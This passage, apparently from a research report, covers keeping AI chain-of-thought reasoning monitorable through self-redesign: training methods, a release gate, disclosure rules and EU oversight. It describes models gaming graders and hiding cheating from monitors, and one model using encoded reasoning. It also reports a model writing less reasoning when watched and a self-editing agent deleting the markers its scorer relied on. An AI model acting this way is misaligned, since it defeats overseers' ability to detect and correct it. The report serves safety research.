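where π is the probability that the model gives to the answer. Take a simpler case with two answers. If the model gives an answer a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought and 0.2 after the other one, the average is 0.5 and the estimate is ln(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.47. If the probability is 0.5 after either chain of thought, the estimate is 0. Nobody has to label any behaviour, and the reward doesn't depend on a particular monitor.

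A high score doesn't guarantee that a monitor can find what it is looking for. If Y is the property of interest, such as whether the model cheated, then

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y).

The text could reveal a lot about the output, such as which method a program will use, without revealing whether the program cheats. All of the information would then be in the last term.

The researchers tested the method on three tasks with deliberate loopholes. In a coding task, a program could pass the two visible tests without solving the problem. In a mathematics task, the grader accepted any negative number as correct. In the third task, the model had to translate theorems into the formal language Lean, and a meaningless statement counted as long as it compiled. The researchers rewarded the models for exploiting these loopholes and for convincing a monitor that they hadn't. They then repeated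 the training with the mutual-information reward added.

| Task | Monitor accuracy without the reward | With it | Cheating without the reward | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 28% | 89% | 72% | 12% |
| Mathematics | 6% | 94% | 97% | 1% |
| Lean | 1% | 51% | 98% | 26% |

The fall in cheating is a stronger result than the monitor's accuracy figures, which look better than they are because a monitor that never raises an alarm is right most of the time when a model rarely cheats. On the mathematics task, such a monitor would have been right almost 99% of the time. The models' chains of thought were also longer than those of models trained on the true goal, at about 1.5 times the length in coding, 1.9 times in mathematics and 5.1 times in Lean. A search that rewarded low compute use would penalize the extra length.

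A model could earn the reward by copying its answer into its reasoning. More than half of the Lean chains of thought contained the complete answer, but removing the copied text barely changed the monitor's accuracy. In another test, the researchers told a larger model how the reward worked and how to exploit it. The share of chains of thought with at least two copies of the answer rose from 4% to 26%, though a judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1%.

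A private code is a more serious problem, because the reward depends on whether the model can use its own text, not on whether people can read it. The researchers created a task in which the best strategy was to solve equations with reasoning that the monitor couldn't follow. In one of five training runs with the mutual-information reward, the model fooled the monitor with encoded reasoning but failed to solve the equations. In three runs it partly succeeded at both, and in the other it stopped trying to fool the monitor.

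In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) add a penalty for changing what a model's chain of thought means. The penalty limits how far the outputs that follow a given chain of thought can shift from those of the original model. For example, if "check the boundary cases" used to lead to careful code, the penalty applies when it leads to something else. They add this as a separate stage after other training and concentrate on the least informative chains of thought.

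The experiment most relevant to an efficiency search first trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to write shorter reasoning. On difficult science questions, this lowered a language model's rating of how complete and legible the chains of thought were from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training stage then recovered 56% of this loss while keeping 80% of the saving in tokens. It recovered only 24% of the loss on competition mathematics, which the model hadn't trained on.

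On a coding model that had learned to hide its cheating, the stage raised the share of cheating that a monitor caught from 1.4% to 37.4%, and the monitor wrongly flagged 3.9% of honest answers. Without the penalty for changed meanings, the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheating but wrongly flagged 20.1% of honest answers. The stage also made a probe 3 to 9 percentage points more accurate at predicting whether the model would respond safely to three sets of harmful requests.

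Even so, much of the text may have little effect on the answer. The researchers looked for passages that changed the probability of the final answer by at least 10 percentage points. On the science questions, 42% of the original gpt-oss-120b's chains of thought contained such a passage, compared with 45% after the extra training, a difference within the margin of error. Some reasoning may work through many small steps that this test would miss, but a company couldn't assume that a model relied on its text just because the text was complete and easy to read. The researchers also induced the hidden cheating on purpose, so it is unclear whether the method would fix problems that arise naturally in stronger models.

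Developers can also make a model's chain of thought harder to monitor without meaning to. Some try to protect it by rewarding or penalising only the model's final output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that a model trained to produce safe-looking outputs may start writing safe-looking reasoning as well. The paper's two countermeasures improved both monitorability and task performance, so preserving oversight doesn't always make a model perform worse.

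None of these methods helps if a redesign moves the reasoning entirely out of text and into vectors. A developer could then train a decoder alongside the vectors, as SIM-CoT does, or build the vectors from word embeddings, as DiffusionGemma does.

### A gate before release

The most direct protection is to stop a company from using a redesigned model until its oversight tools have passed new tests. A gate that combines several of these proposals could work as follows:

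1. **Propose.** The search submits an architecture and a training recipe.
2. **Compute depth.** If the depth is above the ceiling, reject the design or send it to people for review.
3. **Rebuild.** Train the model, then retrain the probes, SAEs and monitors on it. If the developer can't rebuild a required tool, hold the model back.
4. **Test.** Train copies of the model to misbehave in known ways, such as sabotaging code. Set each tool's threshold to give a fixed rate of false alarms on harmless work, and record the share of planted misbehaviour it catches, c_new.
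5. **Compare.** Run the same tests on a fixed reference model to get c_ref, and calculate c_new − c_ref for each behaviour.
6. **Decide.** Accept the model only if the lower end of the confidence interval for every difference is above −m, where m is the largest loss the developer will tolerate. Otherwise reject it and keep the old model.

Resetting the thresholds in step 4 would prevent the surge of false alarms that Shire and Kim found after an update. Using a fixed reference in step 5 prevents small losses from adding up unnoticed.

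The tests have to be large. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of planted sabotage in the old model and 85% in the new one. With 100 cases per model, the difference is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. With 1,000 cases per model, it is more than three standard errors. A developer would need that many cases for each behaviour, which is expensive if the architecture changes every week.

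In April 2026, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI made part of this easier by releasing most of the data from their monitorability tests, along with code for calculating their g-mean² score. OpenAI also promised to report results for its future frontier reasoning models for as long as chain-of-thought monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy. However, a search for new designs could overfit to public tests, so a gate would also need private ones.

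Repeated use makes the gate less reliable even if nobody tries to cheat. If the gate wrongly passes 2% of bad designs and a search submits 1,000 bad designs, about 20 will get through, and the search will choose the fastest. Korbak and colleagues describe a similar effect across training runs. If developers keep using a monitor to find and fix problems in training, they may select models whose misbehaviour the monitor can't detect. A developer could limit this by sending only a few finalists to the gate and using new test cases for each. Some tests should never influence training or the search.

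Planted behaviours may also differ from real ones. A model that researchers trained to sabotage code may represent sabotage differently from a model that learned it by accident, so a probe could detect only the planted version. Redwood Research recommends also testing on misbehaviour from real use. It considers a deliberately flawed model realistic only if the model is at least as hard to audit as today's production models and behaves in ways that plausible training mistakes could produce. But real examples are scarce, and the most dangerous kinds may never have occurred.

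A model may also behave differently when it knows that someone is watching. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes wrote much less reasoning when told that its chain of thought was being monitored. An oversight check is therefore weaker against a model that deliberately hides its reasoning than against a redesign that accidentally makes the model harder to oversee.

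### What companies would have to publish

A requirement that a company enforces privately gives outsiders little reassurance, since the company could lower its standards under commercial pressure without telling them. In their 2025 position paper, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to create standard tests of how well a model's chain of thought can be monitored, publish the results in system cards, and use them when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. Under their proposal, a developer that chose an architecture without a monitorable chain of thought would document that decision. If monitorability fell during training, the developer could return to an earlier version of the model.

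They did not propose a fixed requirement. Directly training a model's reasoning might make the model much safer but slightly less monitorable, and they thought a developer could reasonably accept that. A rule that always protected today's form of written reasoning could rule out such improvements. A requirement could allow exceptions, but only if people outside the search approved each one. Otherwise, one could argue that almost any faster design had other benefits that justified the loss of monitorability.

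Redwood Research goes further than the position paper and asks companies to do three things:

- Report the range of depths across all their general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. This includes research prototypes that the company never releases.
- Share their evidence on monitorability about every six months, and let outside experts see the unredacted results and run their own experiments. A new architecture with much greater depth could trigger an extra review.
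- Publish a policy on architectures that could increase latent reasoning, including how they will weigh performance against monitorability and roughly how much research effort goes into such designs.

Outside reviewers wouldn't necessarily need to see the architecture. They could interview employees, who would also have a way to report false statements to them. A company could also report whether a change improves what a model can do without written reasoning more than expected from its general progress. This would help with a model like Astra, whose exact depth OpenAI hasn't published.

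Covering prototypes matters for self-redesign because a company might use a model to design its successor long before selling the model. It is also cheaper to abandon an unmonitorable architecture early than after building a product around it. But if an AI system revised its architecture every week, a review every six months would miss most of the changes. The extra reviews would then matter more than the regular ones, and somebody would have to decide quickly which changes needed an extra review.

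Europe already has a legal framework for some of the reporting requested in the position paper. Constantin explains that companies that follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI file reports with the AI Office, which supervises these models for the European Commission. They must report on any model that could pose systemic risks by the time they put it on the market. The report must describe the model's architecture in general terms, explain how it differs from the company's other models, and say how the company uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. This last requirement would cover an AI system that designs its successor.

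The company must also report developments that significantly change the risks. The code's examples include new architectures that greatly improve efficiency and a chain of thought that is harder for people to read. The company must generally update the report on its most capable models every six months, or sooner if something seriously undermines its argument that the risks are acceptable. Outside evaluators should get access to the model's chain of thought where one exists.

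The code sets neither a maximum depth nor a minimum level of monitorability, so a company could report a large loss and still argue that the risk was acceptable. The code is also voluntary, and *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) states that companies can show they comply with the underlying law in other ways. The report is due when a model reaches the market, so a company could use the model internally for some time before filing it.

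Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind*, notes that since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has had the legal power to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. But companies still largely decide what counts as safe, which tests are conclusive and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these as choices. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of such decisions, without dictating what companies choose. For a redesign gate, the classification could show who chose the reference model, the planted behaviours and the tolerated loss m.

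Competition is the main obstacle to these proposals. If one company rejects an efficient but opaque design and its rival accepts it, the rival gets a cheaper product. In the toy model, a careful company loses little when ρ is zero, but with ρ = −0.6 it gives up about a third of the gain in each round. Public reporting would help companies show one another that they are keeping to the same limits, and a legal requirement would bind all companies that sell in the same market. Neither would stop a developer elsewhere from using the design. A complying company could reduce its losses by looking for efficient designs that keep the text informative, as work on shorter reasoning begins to do.

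### Keeping the gate out of the system's reach

An oversight requirement is harder to enforce when an AI system redesigns itself than when humans do the engineering, because the system that proposes an architecture may also write the tests, rebuild the probes and maintain the program that decides whether a design passes. It could weaken these checks without trying to escape oversight. For example, if a test kept crashing because the new vectors had a different width, the system might pad the vectors with zeros. The test would run again, but its scores could be meaningless.

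In 2025 researchers at Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia observed a system tampering with a check in this way. Their Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that repeatedly edits its own program, though not the language model inside it. In one experiment, the researchers asked it to edit itself so that it would stop falsely claiming to have used tools, such as a program that runs tests. One version got a perfect score without stopping the false claims. It removed the markers that the scoring code used to detect them, even though it had been told not to change those markers.

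The obvious remedy is to run the gate on a separate computer that the system can't edit. That computer would receive the architecture and weights from the search, calculate the depth, build the tools and run the tests. Karpathy's autoresearch loop already does a simple version of this, since its agent can change the training script but not the evaluation. Separation alone wouldn't have been enough for the Darwin Gödel Machine, because the scoring code depended on markers produced by the program under test. The gate would therefore also have to collect its own data, for instance by capturing activations directly instead of relying on the model's logs.

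A fixed gate will sometimes need to change, because a new architecture can require new tools. If the search could request changes freely, it could in effect write its own tests. People could instead decide whether to approve each change by testing the new gate on older models with known faults, and reject it if it missed faults that the old gate caught. A different AI system, preferably from another family of models, could do much of the testing.

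Another approach is to build the requirement into the rules for self-modification. An early version is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003. This program can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite would serve its stated goal better. A developer could use the same idea to protect an invariant, a property that every permitted change must preserve.

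Some of the properties that oversight needs can be checked in the architecture itself. A program could confirm that only ordinary tokens pass from one step to the next, or that every layer still adds its output to the residual stream. Every design would have to pass this check, however fast it was. But the check can't show that the tokens keep their usual meanings or that a direction in the residual stream still represents deception. Those properties depend on the trained weights, so developers would still have to test them.

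*Defining monitorable and useful goals* describes a way to define an agent's goals so that the agent doesn't care whether anyone monitors it. If this worked, a capable designer would have no reason to attack the gate. It might have no reason to protect the gate either, so it could still choose a faster design that happened to break a probe.

A waiting period would give people time to use these safeguards. A company would finish a new model but not let it help build the next one until a set time had passed. Research would be set back by less than the full wait, because the old model can keep working. If the new model would make research 20% faster, a 30-day wait would lose about 5 days of progress, since the new model could have done the same work in 25 days. The loss would be greater if each model improved more on the last, and companies would then be more tempted to skip the wait.

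The right length of the wait depends on the tools. Thirty days might be enough for simple probes but not for a new kind of memory. A safer rule would end the wait only when the model passes the gate, and would set a minimum time for people to examine the results. The company would also need to define "new model" clearly, because if only major releases counted, an AI system that changed its architecture a little every day might never have to wait.
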